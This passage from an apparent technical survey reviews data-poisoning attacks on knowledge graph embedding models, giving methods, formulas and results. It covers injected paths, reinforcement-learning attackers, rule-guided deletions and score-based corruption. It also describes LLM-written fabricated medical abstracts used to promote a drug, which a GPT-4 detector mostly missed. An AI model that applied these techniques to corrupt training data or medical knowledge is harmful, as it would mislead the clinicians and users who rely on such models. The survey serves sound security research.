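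A researcher could test the reasons Qwen3-8B gave. According to its comments, removing any of the other four triples about pyrexia should hardly affect the target, and inserting "disorder" or "flaw" should do less harm than inserting "unfitness". The researcher could make each edit separately, retrain the victim and compare the target's rank. The deletions could also be tested with less computation by using Kelpie, a program that explains the predictions of KGE models. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) describes how Kelpie freezes most of the trained vectors and retrains only those connected with the target's subject. This requires access to the victim, which a data-only attacker lacks.

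## Making a model accept a false fact

An attacker who wants to weaken a model's prediction of a true fact can search the graph for the triples that support it. A false fact usually has little support in the graph, so an attacker who wants the model to predict it has to add supporting triples. For instance, a drug's seller might want a model trained on a medical graph to rank the drug among the treatments for a common disease.

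The search is much larger when the attacker adds triples than when it deletes them. In FB15k-237, a deletion attack has only about 75 triples around the target's two entities to choose from. To connect the same two entities with a new two-step path, the attacker can pick any of 14,541 linking entities and any of 237 relations for each step, which gives about 817 million paths. A false answer may also have to rise thousands of places in the ranking, while a true one needs to fall only a few. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found it easier to raise false facts than to lower true ones, but their false facts already ranked just below the top.

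The simplest method is to add the false fact to the graph, since training raises the scores of the triples in the graph. But then anyone who checks the graph can see the false fact. The attacker also needs the model's other predictions to stay accurate, because the owner would stop using a visibly broken model.

### Injecting a path

*MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a "model-agnostic, semantic and stealthy" attack designed for these conditions. The attacker, who sees nothing of the victim model, inserts an "indicative path" rather than the false fact itself. This path is a chain of triples from the false fact's subject to its object, from which the model should infer the missing link. By contrast, the rule-based attack in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* can delete part of a two-step path that supports a true fact.

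Suppose the false fact is (Ana, nationality, Japan). A suitable path is (Ana, born_in, Osaka) and (Osaka, located_in, Japan). The second triple is true and probably already in the graph. If it is, the attacker needs to insert only the first.

The main theoretical claim of *MaSS* is that the plausibility of the triples on the path determines whether the attack succeeds. For TransE, a short calculation shows why this should be so. Write **z** for the vector of the linking entity (Osaka) and **r**₁ and **r**₂ for the two relations on the path. Then

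$$\lVert \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{o}\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}_1-\mathbf{z}\rVert + \lVert \mathbf{z}+\mathbf{r}_2-\mathbf{o}\rVert + \lVert \mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}_1-\mathbf{r}_2\rVert$$

The left side is the false fact's score without its minus sign. The first two terms on the right are the same quantity for the two path triples, and the third measures how far the relation vectors are from composing. If the path triples score −0.3 and −0.1 after retraining and the third term is 0.2, the false fact must score at least −0.6. This is a fairly good score, though another answer may still score higher.

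A few edits hardly change a relation's vector, so the attacker should choose relations that already compose, such as those in a high-confidence two-step rule. The attack also requires the path triples to fit well after the model has trained on them. If the graph also records that Ana was born in Seville, TransE has to place Seville and Osaka near the same point to fit both birthplaces, so the false one, Osaka, will fit less well.

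Only the scores after retraining matter here. If all three terms were already small, the model would give the false fact a high score without any attack. The most useful triples are therefore those that the model does not yet score very highly but can easily learn. Zhang and colleagues' direct attack looks for false triples of the same kind.

The claim may also help explain why Bhardwaj and colleagues' composition attack did so little damage to DistMult, since their formula for the linking entity favours implausible triples.

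The search for a path has two further requirements. First, the added facts must make sense, which You et al. say earlier attacks neglected. CRIAGE, for example, produced a fact in which a football club plays for a person. Second, the attack must leave the model's normal behaviour intact, so that it gives wrong answers only to the chosen queries.

You et al. tested MaSS on six typical KGE models, which the attack did not access, and measured both its success rate and its effect on normal predictions. Their tests on FB15k-237 included DeepPath, a reinforcement learning method that reasons over paths in the graph. An injected path is an obvious way to mislead such a method, so success against DeepPath is weaker evidence that the attack works on models that only combine vectors.

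### Learning from changes in the target's score

An attacker who can get scores from the victim model can use trial and error instead of a theory of paths. *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs* (Banerjee, Chu and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward. The program, RATA (Risk Aware Targeted Attacker), only adds triples, because research on other kinds of graph had found deletions easy to detect.

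RATA also has to avoid suspicion. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a moderator might screen new facts with the KGE model itself, so they define the exposure risk of a triple as one minus its plausibility score. (This makes sense only if scores run from 0 to 1.) For a target $t$ in graph $G$, the attacker looks for a set of additions $D$ that solves

$$\max_D \; f_G(t) - f_{G\cup D}(t) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \rho(D) \le \beta$$

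Here $f_G$ is the score from a model trained on $G$, $\rho$ is the exposure risk and $\beta$ is the risk budget. The risk of a set is either the sum of the individual risks or the largest of them. If the risks are summed, ten triples with plausibility 0.95 use as much of the budget as one with plausibility 0.5.

The learning problem has three parts:

- **State:** the vectors of all the facts now in the graph, and the risk budget that remains.
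- **Action:** adding one triple that the budget still allows. Three neural networks choose its subject, relation and object in turn. In a graph the size of FB15k-237, this replaces one choice among 50 billion triples with three choices among about 29,000 options in all.
- **Reward:** nothing until the last addition, and then $(1 - 1/T + \varepsilon)\,(f_G(t) - f_{G\cup D}(t))$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.

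Giving the reward only at the end allows for triples that do harm only in combination. The factor with $T$ favours longer sequences, in which each triple has to be less risky. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, lowering the target's score by 0.30 earns a reward of 0.15 after two steps and 0.27 after ten. By default, RATA makes 100 attempts of up to 50 additions each.

Banerjee and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but it needs much more than access to the data. The program has to query the scores and risks of triples, and its reward depends on the target's score after the model is trained on the altered graph. Taken literally, the method requires training 100 models to make 100 attempts on one target, starting from the original graph each time. No outsider could make a bank retrain its model that often and undo the edits each time. The state also contains vectors, which an attacker could not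 get from a service that returns only scores. A realistic attacker would therefore have to train RATA on a surrogate, and the attack's success would depend on how well RATA's choices transferred to the real model.

The paper discusses both raising the scores of false facts and lowering those of true ones, but its experiments only lower the scores of true facts from the test sets. To promote a false fact, an attacker would reverse the sign of the score difference. The table gives the targets' MRR on WN18 before and after the attacks. The percentages are shares of the risk of the older attacks when they had no limit.

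| Targets | Victim | Before | Direct attack | RATA, 70% of risk | RATA, 100% of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | TransE | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Highly plausible | DistMult | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Less plausible | TransE | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Less plausible | DistMult | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

For highly plausible targets, RATA matched the direct attack with at most about 80% of the risk. CRIAGE did slightly more damage to DistMult, at 0.27. When Banerjee and colleagues removed the riskiest triples from the older attacks to fit a tighter budget, those attacks weakened faster than RATA.

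The less plausible targets are closer to the problem of promoting a false fact, and RATA with 70% of the risk achieved little on them. Banerjee and colleagues explain that facts related to an implausible target tend to be implausible too, so adding them uses more of the budget. An attacker promoting a false fact should face the same difficulty, because false facts usually start with a low score.

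### Poisoning the text behind the graph

MaSS and RATA both assume that the attacker can put triples into the graph. Many medical graphs have no public editing page, because software extracts their facts from published papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), tested whether a single fabricated abstract could change the predictions of a model trained on such a graph. (This is a different group from the one behind PLM-Attack.)

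Yang and colleagues built a graph from 3,818,528 abstracts, linking 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. They used DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx to rank the drugs as treatments for a given disease. They first inserted one false link between a drug and a disease directly into the graph rather than through text. The share of target drugs ranked in the top ten for the chosen disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%. ConvE was less sensitive than the other two models, which they attribute to its many shared parameters.

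They then checked whether false text could produce a link at all, using crudely altered copies of real abstracts to try to connect 2,000 unlinked drug-disease pairs. Each of four extraction programs recorded a link for at least 30% of the pairs.

The full attack, Scorpius, selects a missing link near the drug and the disease, which need not be the direct link between them. A language model writes an abstract that asserts the link, and a second model specialised in biomedical text revises it. To choose the link, Scorpius multiplies two probabilities:

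$$p(x) = \frac{e^{a(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{a(y)}} \times \frac{e^{b(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{b(y)}}$$

Here $a(x)$ is an estimate, calculated with an influence function, of how much link $x$ would help the false fact, and $b(x)$ is the link's current plausibility. Multiplying these exponentials adds $a$ and $b$ in the exponent, so the link with the highest sum is chosen. RATA sets a limit on risk, whereas Scorpius trades risk off against effect, and its choice depends more on whichever score varies more between candidates.

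One abstract moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. Yang and colleagues treat direct insertion as an upper bound for Scorpius, so this figure and the 64.3% above were probably measured on different sets of pairs.

A single abstract among 3.8 million can make the model accept a false fact because an average entity in the graph has only about ten links, so one more is a substantial part of what the model learns about it. When papers disagree about how two entities are related, the extraction software takes a majority vote, but if no other paper links the two, the false abstract alone determines the relation. Drugs that were rare in the literature or new to the graph were easier to promote. The main experiment used the 80 most frequently mentioned drugs, so it may understate the danger for obscure ones.

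Larger and more varied graphs were more resistant to attack. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers.

Yang and colleagues also tested defences. At its strictest setting, a filter that removed suspicious links weakened the attack considerably, but it also removed many true links and made the model's predictions worse. They also used GPT-4 to detect harmful papers from their text, but it missed 78.2% of the fabricated abstracts at a comparably strict setting.

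To carry out the attack, the attacker in this study only has to publish a paper, but choosing the link with the influence function requires full access to a trained KGE model. The selection also requires knowledge of the defender's filter, because it excludes any link the filter would reject. A real attacker could approximate the model, since the abstracts and extraction methods are public, but would have to guess the filter. The results therefore show what a well-informed attacker could do.

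Poisoned documents also threaten systems without embedding models. *KEPo* (2026) describes an attack on GraphRAG, a method in which a language model answers questions using a graph built from documents.

### Access, budget and stealth

The three attacks differ too much in their targets and measures for a comparison of their success rates to mean anything.

| | MaSS | RATA | Scorpius |
|---|---|---|---|
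| Effect tested | Raising false facts | Lowering true facts | Raising a drug's rank for a disease |
| Way in | Adding triples | Adding triples | Publishing text |
| Information about the model | None | Scores and risks on request | Gradients and second derivatives of a trained model, and the filter's decisions |
| Budget | The triples on the injected paths | A limit on exposure risk, and at most 50 triples by default | One abstract |
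| Stealth | Sensible facts, and normal answers to other queries | Additions that the model finds plausible | A plausible link in fluent text |
| Test after retraining | Success measured on infected models | Models trained on clean and poisoned graphs compared | Graph construction and model training repeated with the false abstract |

MaSS is the only data-only attack of the three. Its attacker cannot read the victim's scores, so they must estimate a path's plausibility from the graph or a surrogate model. Scorpius has the most realistic method of adding a link to the graph, but it chooses that link using nearly white-box information.

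"Stealth" means different things in these studies. MaSS protects the model's other predictions, whereas RATA tries to get each new triple past a moderator. Banerjee and colleagues measured only the targets' ranks, so RATA's additions might have passed the moderator but harmed enough other predictions for the owner to notice.

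## Using rules to lower accuracy across the whole graph

A targeted attacker can search the triples around one prediction, but an untargeted attacker must consider every triple in the training graph for deletion. Zhao and colleagues score each triple by how much it supports the logical rules that summarise the graph. If a model's accuracy depends on learning these rules, weakening them should make predictions worse across the whole graph.

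The attack needs only the training graph. It has to rank every triple in the graph, whereas the rule-based attack in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* looks for the best rule behind one target.

### Learning the rules

The rules come from NCRL, a neural network described in *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Cheng, Ahmed and Sun, 2023). NCRL is trained on paths sampled by random walks to predict which relation links the two ends of a path. For example, if someone was born in Osaka, Osaka is in Japan, and the person's nationality is Japan, the path "born_in, located_in" is a training example with the answer "nationality". If no triple links the two ends, the answer is "null".

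For a path of two relations, NCRL computes a vector **w** and compares it with a vector for each relation:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}W_Q\,(HW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The rows of $H$ are the relation vectors, plus **w** to represent "null". $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number for each relation is the score of the rule with that relation as its head. NCRL first shortens longer paths by merging neighbouring relations, so "mother, mother, son" becomes "grandmother, son" and then "uncle".

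Zhao and colleagues use this score as the rule's confidence. Unlike AnyBURL's confidence, it does not measure the share of the rule's predictions that are correct. The scores for one path add up to 1, so when two relations both follow reliably from the same path, the total is divided between them.

### Deleting the conclusions of good rules

For each relation, the attack takes the 50 most confident rules that have it as their head. It then grounds each rule everywhere it fits in the graph. A triple $t$ earns the confidence of every rule $\varphi$ that leads to it:

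$$f(t,\varphi) = \begin{cases}\mathrm{conf}(\varphi) & \text{if } t \text{ is the head of a grounding of } \varphi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad F(t) = \underset{\varphi \in \Psi_m}{\mathrm{Pool}}\; f(t,\varphi)$$

$\Psi_m$ is the set of selected rules, with $m = 50$ per relation, and Pool is an operation such as the mean or the maximum. The attacker deletes the triples with the highest $F$ until the budget runs out.

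Pooling by maximum and pooling by mean can rank triples differently. Suppose triple A follows from one rule with confidence 0.9 and triple B from three rules with confidence 0.6 each. The maximum ranks A first, while the mean ranks B first. This is because the mean divides every total by the same number of rules, and B's total is 1.8 compared with 0.9 for A.

A triple gets a score only when it is the conclusion of a rule. The triple (Osaka, located_in, Japan) may help to derive the nationality of everyone born in Osaka, but it gets a score only if some other rule derives it.

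### An example with twelve facts

Suppose a graph contains the facts in this table and also places Osaka in Japan, Seville in Spain and Lyon in France.

| Person | born_in | nationality | studied_in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko | Osaka | Japan | |
| Bruno | Seville | Spain | Osaka |
| Chloé | Lyon | France | Lyon |
| Dai | Osaka | | |

The birth rule is (X, nationality, Y) ← (X, born_in, Z), (Z, located_in, Y). Three of its four predictions are in the graph, so its support (the number of predictions in the graph) is 3 and its confidence (the fraction in the graph) is 0.75. This example uses counts, as AnyBURL does, because NCRL's scores depend on training. The fourth prediction, that Dai is Japanese, is true but missing from the graph, like the facts in a test set.

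| Rule | Edit | Predictions | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | None | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Birth | Delete (Aiko, nationality, Japan) | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Birth | Delete (Aiko, born_in, Osaka) | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Birth | Delete (Osaka, located_in, Japan) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Study | None | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Study | Add (Bruno, nationality, Japan) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Deleting Aiko's nationality, as this attack would, lowers the rule's confidence the most, because the rule still predicts that fact and the prediction now counts as an error. This deletion also removes evidence from which a model could learn the rule. Deleting Osaka's location raises the confidence to 1 but removes a fact needed to apply the rule, so the rule can no longer predict Dai's nationality. An attack that also scored facts for appearing in rule bodies might therefore do more damage, though Zhao and colleagues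 did not test one.

The last two rows concern the false rule that people have the nationality of the country where they studied. It predicts Chloé's nationality correctly but not Bruno's. Adding one false triple about Bruno makes the rule look perfect, and more reliable than the birth rule.

### Adding conclusions for bad rules

The addition attack produces such triples in bulk:

1. For each relation, take the 10 rules with the lowest confidence.
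2. In each rule, pick one relation from the body at random and replace it with the relation most correlated with it.
3. Apply the rewritten rules to the graph and collect the triples they lead to.
4. Sample from these triples, following the distribution of relations, until the budget runs out.

The correlation of relation $r_i$ with relation $r$ is the share of entities with $r$ that also have $r_i$:

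$$\mathrm{cor}(r \to r_i) = \frac{|\{e : r \in N(e) \text{ and } r_i \in N(e)\}|}{|\{e : r \in N(e)\}|}$$

Here $N(e)$ is the set of relations in the triples about entity $e$. In the example, born_in involves seven entities, the four people and the three cities. Four of these also appear in studied_in triples, which gives a correlation of 4/7, or 0.57. For nationality and located_in, the correlation is 3/7. The attack would therefore replace born_in with studied_in, which turns the birth rule into the study rule.

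A random replacement often produces a rule that fits nothing in the graph. For instance, if has_job replaced located_in, the rule would apply only to people born in a city that has a job. Choosing the replacement by correlation was crucial against DistMult on WN18RR. The MRR was 0.393 before the attack, 0.399 after additions from randomly rewritten rules, and 0.244 after additions from rules rewritten by correlation.

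The procedure doesn't ensure that the added triples are false. A rewritten rule can lead to a true fact that the graph lacks, and adding it could improve the victim model's accuracy. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues found that some additions raise a model's MRR.

### Damage to seven models

Zhao and colleagues attacked ordinary embedding models (TransE, DistMult and ComplEx); graph neural networks (R-GCN and CompGCN), which compute an entity's vector partly from those of its neighbours; and models that predict missing facts with learned rules (RNNLogic and NCRL). The attack budgets ranged from 5% to 25% of the training triples. The tables give the MRR over the whole test set at the 10% budget, which is about 27,200 edits on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR.

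**WN18RR**

| Victim | No attack | Random deletion | Rule-guided deletion | Random addition | Rule-guided addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.154 |
| DistMult | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.244 |
| ComplEx | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.387 | 0.440 | 0.333 |
| R-GCN | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.304 | 0.359 | 0.376 |
| CompGCN | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.444 | 0.458 |
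| RNNLogic | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.329 | 0.441 | 0.394 |
| NCRL | 0.235 | 0.267 | 0.240 | 0.214 | 0.186 |

**FB15k-237**

| Victim | No attack | Random deletion | Rule-guided deletion | Random addition | Rule-guided addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| DistMult | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| ComplEx | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.276 | 0.259 |
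| R-GCN | 0.277 | 0.247 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.254 |
| CompGCN | 0.352 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.346 | 0.348 |
| RNNLogic | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.324 |
| NCRL | 0.407 | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.362 | 0.344 |

On WN18RR, deleting facts chosen by rules did more damage to every victim than deleting facts at random. On FB15k-237, the two methods did almost the same damage to the three embedding models, and random deletion did more damage to both graph neural networks. Most of the harm on FB15k-237 came from losing a tenth of the data, regardless of which tenth. Zhao and colleagues emphasise Hits@10, the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten. By that measure, their deletions did the most damage to all seven victims on FB15k-237, but the advantage over random deletion was only about one percentage point for the embedding models.

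The additions affected embedding models more on WN18RR. DistMult's MRR fell by 38%, while its Hits@10 fell by only 10%, from 52.9% to 47.7%. Many correct answers must have dropped a few places but stayed in the top ten, which is consistent with the false triples raising a few other candidates above them.

The choice of measure also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that most models resist additions better than deletions, with TransE as the exception. The conclusion holds for Hits@10, but by MRR, additions did more damage than deletions on WN18RR to all three embedding models and to NCRL. To explain TransE's weakness on FB15k-237, Zhao and colleagues compared its relation vectors before and after the attacks. Relations of the same type, such as those about films, normally have similar vectors. These vectors stayed similar after the deletions but became much less alike after the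 additions.

The other baselines were three white-box attacks by Bhardwaj and colleagues, based on cosine similarity, gradient similarity and composition. These attacks need targets and a model, so Zhao and colleagues gave them randomly chosen training triples as targets and TransE as the model. On WN18RR, the cosine and gradient deletions did less damage than random deletion to every victim model except NCRL. This is weak evidence against the usefulness of white-box access, since the attacks had the wrong targets and, for six of the seven victims, the wrong model.

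Zhao and colleagues also compared their addition attack with the composition attack, giving both the same budget and using only test facts that TransE had ranked in its top ten. The addition attack lowered the MRR from 0.516 to 0.471 on FB15k-237 and from 0.415 to 0.370 on WN18RR. The composition attack lowered it to 0.493 and 0.397, respectively.

### Sparse graphs and deletions

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the robustness of graph neural networks and rule-based models depends heavily on how dense the graph is. Graph neural networks draw on an entity's neighbours, so they lose information with each missing link. A prediction from a two-step rule counts as correct only where three triples are present, two for the body and one for the head. If a tenth of all triples disappear at random, only about 73% (0.9³) of these sets of three remain. A dense graph usually has other routes between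 the same two entities.

The results partly support this. The rule-guided deletions lowered the MRR of the two graph neural networks by 9% to 10% on FB15k-237 and by 19% on the much sparser WN18RR. The embedding models also lost more on the sparser graph, but the increase was smaller, from 8–9% to 11–15%. R-GCN's accuracy also dropped sharply as the number of deletions grew, although the rule-guided additions in the table did not lower its MRR on WN18RR. However, the comparison covers only two graphs, and they differ in other ways too, including the number of relations (237 and 11).

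The two rule-based models behaved very differently. RNNLogic lost 24% of its MRR on FB15k-237 and 29% on WN18RR, the largest loss from deletion on each graph. NCRL lost 16% on FB15k-237, but its MRR rose slightly on WN18RR. NCRL may not have been working well on WN18RR even before the attack. Its MRR there was 0.235, far below DistMult's 0.393, whereas Cheng and colleagues found it comparable to embedding models on that graph. Zhao and colleagues average the two models when they compare classes, which hides this difference.

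### Why additions mislead NCRL

On WN18RR, the rule-guided additions lowered NCRL's Hits@10 from 60.9% to 43.7%, the largest drop of any attacked model. On FB15k-237, it fell from 54.1% to 49.2%, and only TransE lost more. NCRL may be so sensitive because of how it is trained. Each added triple is the conclusion of a false rule, so it gives the two ends of a path a link they did not have before. When NCRL samples that path, it gets a training example for the false rule.

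The rules NCRL learned after the attack fit this explanation. For the hypernym relation in WN18RR, NCRL gave high confidence to many false rules, and its predictions for that relation got worse. For professions in FB15k-237, the additions disrupted the good rules, and Hits@10 fell steeply.

The attacker also used NCRL, the victim's own rule learner, to choose the triples. An attacker with access only to the data might not have this advantage. Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with rules from RNNLogic, and NCRL's Hits@10 on WN18RR still fell to 48.0%, so the shared rule learner accounts for only a small part of the damage.

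The choice of rule learner mattered more for deletions. On WN18RR, deletions chosen with NCRL's rules lowered TransE's Hits@10 from 49.9% to 42.4%. Deletions chosen with RNNLogic's rules lowered it only to 46.9%, while deleting triples at random lowered it to 45.2%. Rules with three triples in the body did less damage to TransE and DistMult than rules with two.

### What the attack requires

How well the attack can work is limited by how well short rules describe the graph. Memariani and colleagues raise this limitation in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, where they choose triples by plausibility scores instead. In a graph with few such regularities, most triples would get a low score from the rules or none, so the attacker would have little basis for choosing between them.

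They also object to the computation needed to learn rules and ground them on large graphs. Learning is fairly quick with NCRL, which took Cheng and colleagues 77 seconds to train on WN18RR and 410 seconds on FB15k-237. Grounding is probably the greater burden. With 50 rules for each of 237 relations, the attacker has to find every match in FB15k-237 for as many as 11,850 rules, and the number of matches can grow quickly in a dense graph.

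Memariani and colleagues did not compare their attack with this one, partly because the code was not public. Even the smallest budget in the experiments, 5% of the training triples, means about 13,600 edits to FB15k-237. An outsider would struggle to make that many changes to a monitored graph unnoticed.

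## Using returned scores or a substitute model

Every KGE model produces plausibility scores, so an attacker can use them to guide an untargeted attack even when short rules describe the graph poorly. The attacker can query the victim model for its scores or use a surrogate model's scores.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found almost no correlation between a triple's plausibility and its influence. But this rules out only a steady rise or fall in influence as plausibility increases. If the most influential triples had middling plausibility scores, the correlation could still be close to zero, and an attacker could use the scores to narrow the search.

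### Corrupting one tenth of the graph at a time

Memariani and colleagues tested this idea in *When Confidence Turns Against You*. Their attack has five steps:

1. Train a surrogate model for 100 passes over the graph and use it to score every training triple.
2. Sort the triples by score and divide them into ten equal groups, or quantiles, from Q1 (the lowest scores) to Q10 (the highest).
3. Choose one quantile and draw triples from it at random, up to a budget of 2%, 4% or 6% of the whole training set.
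4. In each of these triples, replace the subject, the relation or the object with a random alternative from the graph.
5. Retrain the victim on the altered graph and measure its MRR on the test set.

Each edit removes a true triple and adds one that is almost certainly false, so the graph stays the same size. A quantile contains 10% of the triples, so the largest budget is enough to corrupt three-fifths of a quantile, or about 16,300 edits in FB15k-237.

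The attack uses only the order of the scores, so a service that converts its scores into probabilities reveals just as much, as long as it converts them all in the same way. The attack also needs each score only once, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack needs the target's score after every retraining. Even so, scoring all of FB15k-237 through a public service would take up to 272,115 queries, and a service that returned only its best few answers might never return the low scores.

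Memariani and colleagues used a surrogate model to simulate the replies of a real service rather than querying one, and they do not specify how closely it resembled each victim. The results show roughly how useful the victim's own scores would be to an attacker if the surrogate was the same type of model, or how well the attack transfers if it was a different type. In either case, anyone with a copy of the graph could choose the same edits without contacting the victim.

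### Random corruption as the baseline

To test whether the scores help, Memariani and colleagues compared the attack with the same number of corruptions made at random across the graph. They adapted this baseline from *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version of that study, *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (2024), tested random corruption on five models and five graphs.

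Kapoor and colleagues corrupted between 1% and 64% of the training examples by replacing either the subject or the relation, with equal probability. For instance, (Einstein, born_in, Ulm) could become (Laplace, born_in, Ulm) or (Einstein, capital_of, Ulm). On four of the five graphs, nearly all the models became clearly less accurate when 32% or 64% of the examples were corrupt. MuRE and Keci already lost accuracy on FB15k-237 at 8%. On NELL-995-h100, a graph of facts extracted by software, corruption had little or no effect. Small amounts of corruption sometimes raised the MRR, as with DistMult on UMLS, a small medical graph. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a little noise stops some models from fitting the training facts too closely.

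Random corruption did much more damage in the later experiments, where corrupting 6% of UMLS lowered DistMult's MRR by 14.7%. One possible reason is that Kapoor and colleagues corrupted a share of each mini-batch, the small group of examples processed at one time. If the software drew a new sample each time, as their description suggests, each true fact still reached the model intact in about 92% of the passes at a corruption rate of 8%. An attacker who edits the stored graph removes the true fact from every pass, so the later baseline is more realistic.

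Kapoor and colleagues also tampered with the training labels, which mark the correct objects for each subject-relation pair. Inverting the labels for a single pair in WN18RR can mark over 40,000 false facts as true. Inverting labels at even a very low rate brought every model's MRR close to zero on the three larger graphs. But this attack requires access to the training process, not just the ability to edit the graph.

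### Which scores are vulnerable

Memariani and colleagues attacked eight models on five graphs and repeated each experiment with six random seeds. They describe 34 versions of each graph: one clean, plus ten quantiles and one random baseline at each of three budgets. This design gives 8,160 runs, but they report 9,792, which is the number six graphs would give.

Which scores were most vulnerable depended on the graph's density. KINSHIP (a graph of family ties) and UMLS are even denser than FB15k-237, with about 206 and 97 triples per entity by the counts in *Mind The Margins*, while NELL-995-h100 is about as sparse as WN18RR. On the three dense graphs, the attack usually did the most damage by corrupting triples in the upper quantiles, often Q7 to Q9 instead of Q10. On the two sparse graphs, the lower quantiles were often more vulnerable, although this varied more between models and budgets.

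Memariani and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well other facts support each triple. In a dense graph, the model has barely learned the lowest-scoring triples, so losing them does little harm. Many of the highest-scoring triples are supported by other facts that can make up for their loss. The triples just below them are well learned but have less support. In a sparse graph, even a poorly learned triple is a large part of what the model has learned about an entity. This explanation is plausible, but Memariani and colleagues did not measure how much support the corrupted triples had.

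The table shows selected results, including some where random corruption did more harm than the attack. For each setting, the paper reports the attack's result from its most damaging quantile.

| Graph | Victim | Budget | MRR loss, random corruption | MRR loss, most damaging quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | TransH | 6% | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| UMLS | RotatE | 6% | 10.1% | 6.3% |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 6% | 8.2% | 12.4% |
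| FB15k-237 | Keci | 4% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| NELL-995-h100 | ComplEx | 2% | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| WN18RR | QMult | 2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| WN18RR | DualE | 2% | 1.3% | 37.7% |
| WN18RR | DualE | 4% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| WN18RR | DualE | 6% | 30.9% | 44.5% |

The largest loss, 44.5%, was for DualE, a model in which each relation combines a rotation with a shift. This result is far from typical, since the attack's median advantage over random corruption was just under three percentage points across all 120 combinations of graph, model and budget. Corrupting 2% of the triples also damaged DualE more than corrupting 4%. Doubling the number of edits should not help the model, so chance probably accounts for several points of these losses.

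### Ten attempts against one

Random corruption did more harm than the attack in only five of the 120 settings. Three of these are in the table, and the other two were RotatE on UMLS at 4% and MuRE on NELL-995-h100 at 6%. The comparison favours the attack because it uses the best of ten quantiles but only a single random baseline, so the attack may be less reliable than this count suggests.

If the scores carried no information, each quantile would be just another random sample of triples, and the baseline would be the most damaging of the eleven samples about one time in eleven. The attack would then beat the baseline in about 109 of the 120 settings, compared with the 115 observed.

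Chance could also explain the size of the advantage. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. If chance gave each quantile's six-run average a standard deviation of two points, picking the largest would produce an apparent advantage of about three points, close to the median advantage in the paper.

A real attacker has to choose one quantile in advance. The results suggest choosing an upper quantile for a dense graph and a lower one for a sparse graph, but Memariani and colleagues found this pattern in the same data they used to measure the damage. A fair test would apply the rule to new graphs. A wrong choice could also do less harm than random corruption. Random corruption draws from all ten quantiles, so if some do more harm than it does, others probably do less.

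Memariani and colleagues also ran paired t-tests, which avoid part of this problem because they compare each quantile with the baseline separately. The test takes the difference between the losses from the attack and from random corruption for each seed, then checks whether the average difference is large relative to how much the differences vary. With six seeds and the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the average has to be at least 1.05 times the standard deviation of the differences. A significant result means chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation for the difference in that setting.

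There were 1,200 such comparisons (120 settings with ten quantiles each), and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. If the tests were two-sided and the scores were worthless, about 30 would still show a false advantage for the attack. False positives should be spread evenly over the quantiles, but on the dense graphs the significant results cluster in the upper quantiles, with few in the lower half. This pattern is better evidence that scores help to locate influential triples than the table of maximum losses is. The tests do not show how much damage an attacker could do without knowing the best quantile, or whether scores from a real service would work as well as simulated ones.

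### Comparing a triple with its rivals

Sorting all triples by score has another weakness. Some relations get higher scores than others, so a triple may be in a high quantile only because of its relation. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues avoid this by comparing each triple with rival answers to the same query. They define the separation margin as

$$\mathrm{Sep}(s,r,o) = f(s,r,o) - Q_{0.99}\big\{\, f(s,r,e) : (s,r,e) \notin G \,\big\}$$

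The set in braces contains the scores of all rivals, which are the entities $e$ that the training graph $G$ does not list as answers to (s, r, ?). $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile of these scores, so a positive margin means that the triple scores higher than at least 99% of its rivals.

This example uses two of Karl's triples, with invented scores and 200 rivals for each. For each triple, two rivals (1%) may score above the boundary, so it equals the third-highest rival score.

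| Triple | Score | Three highest rival scores | Boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
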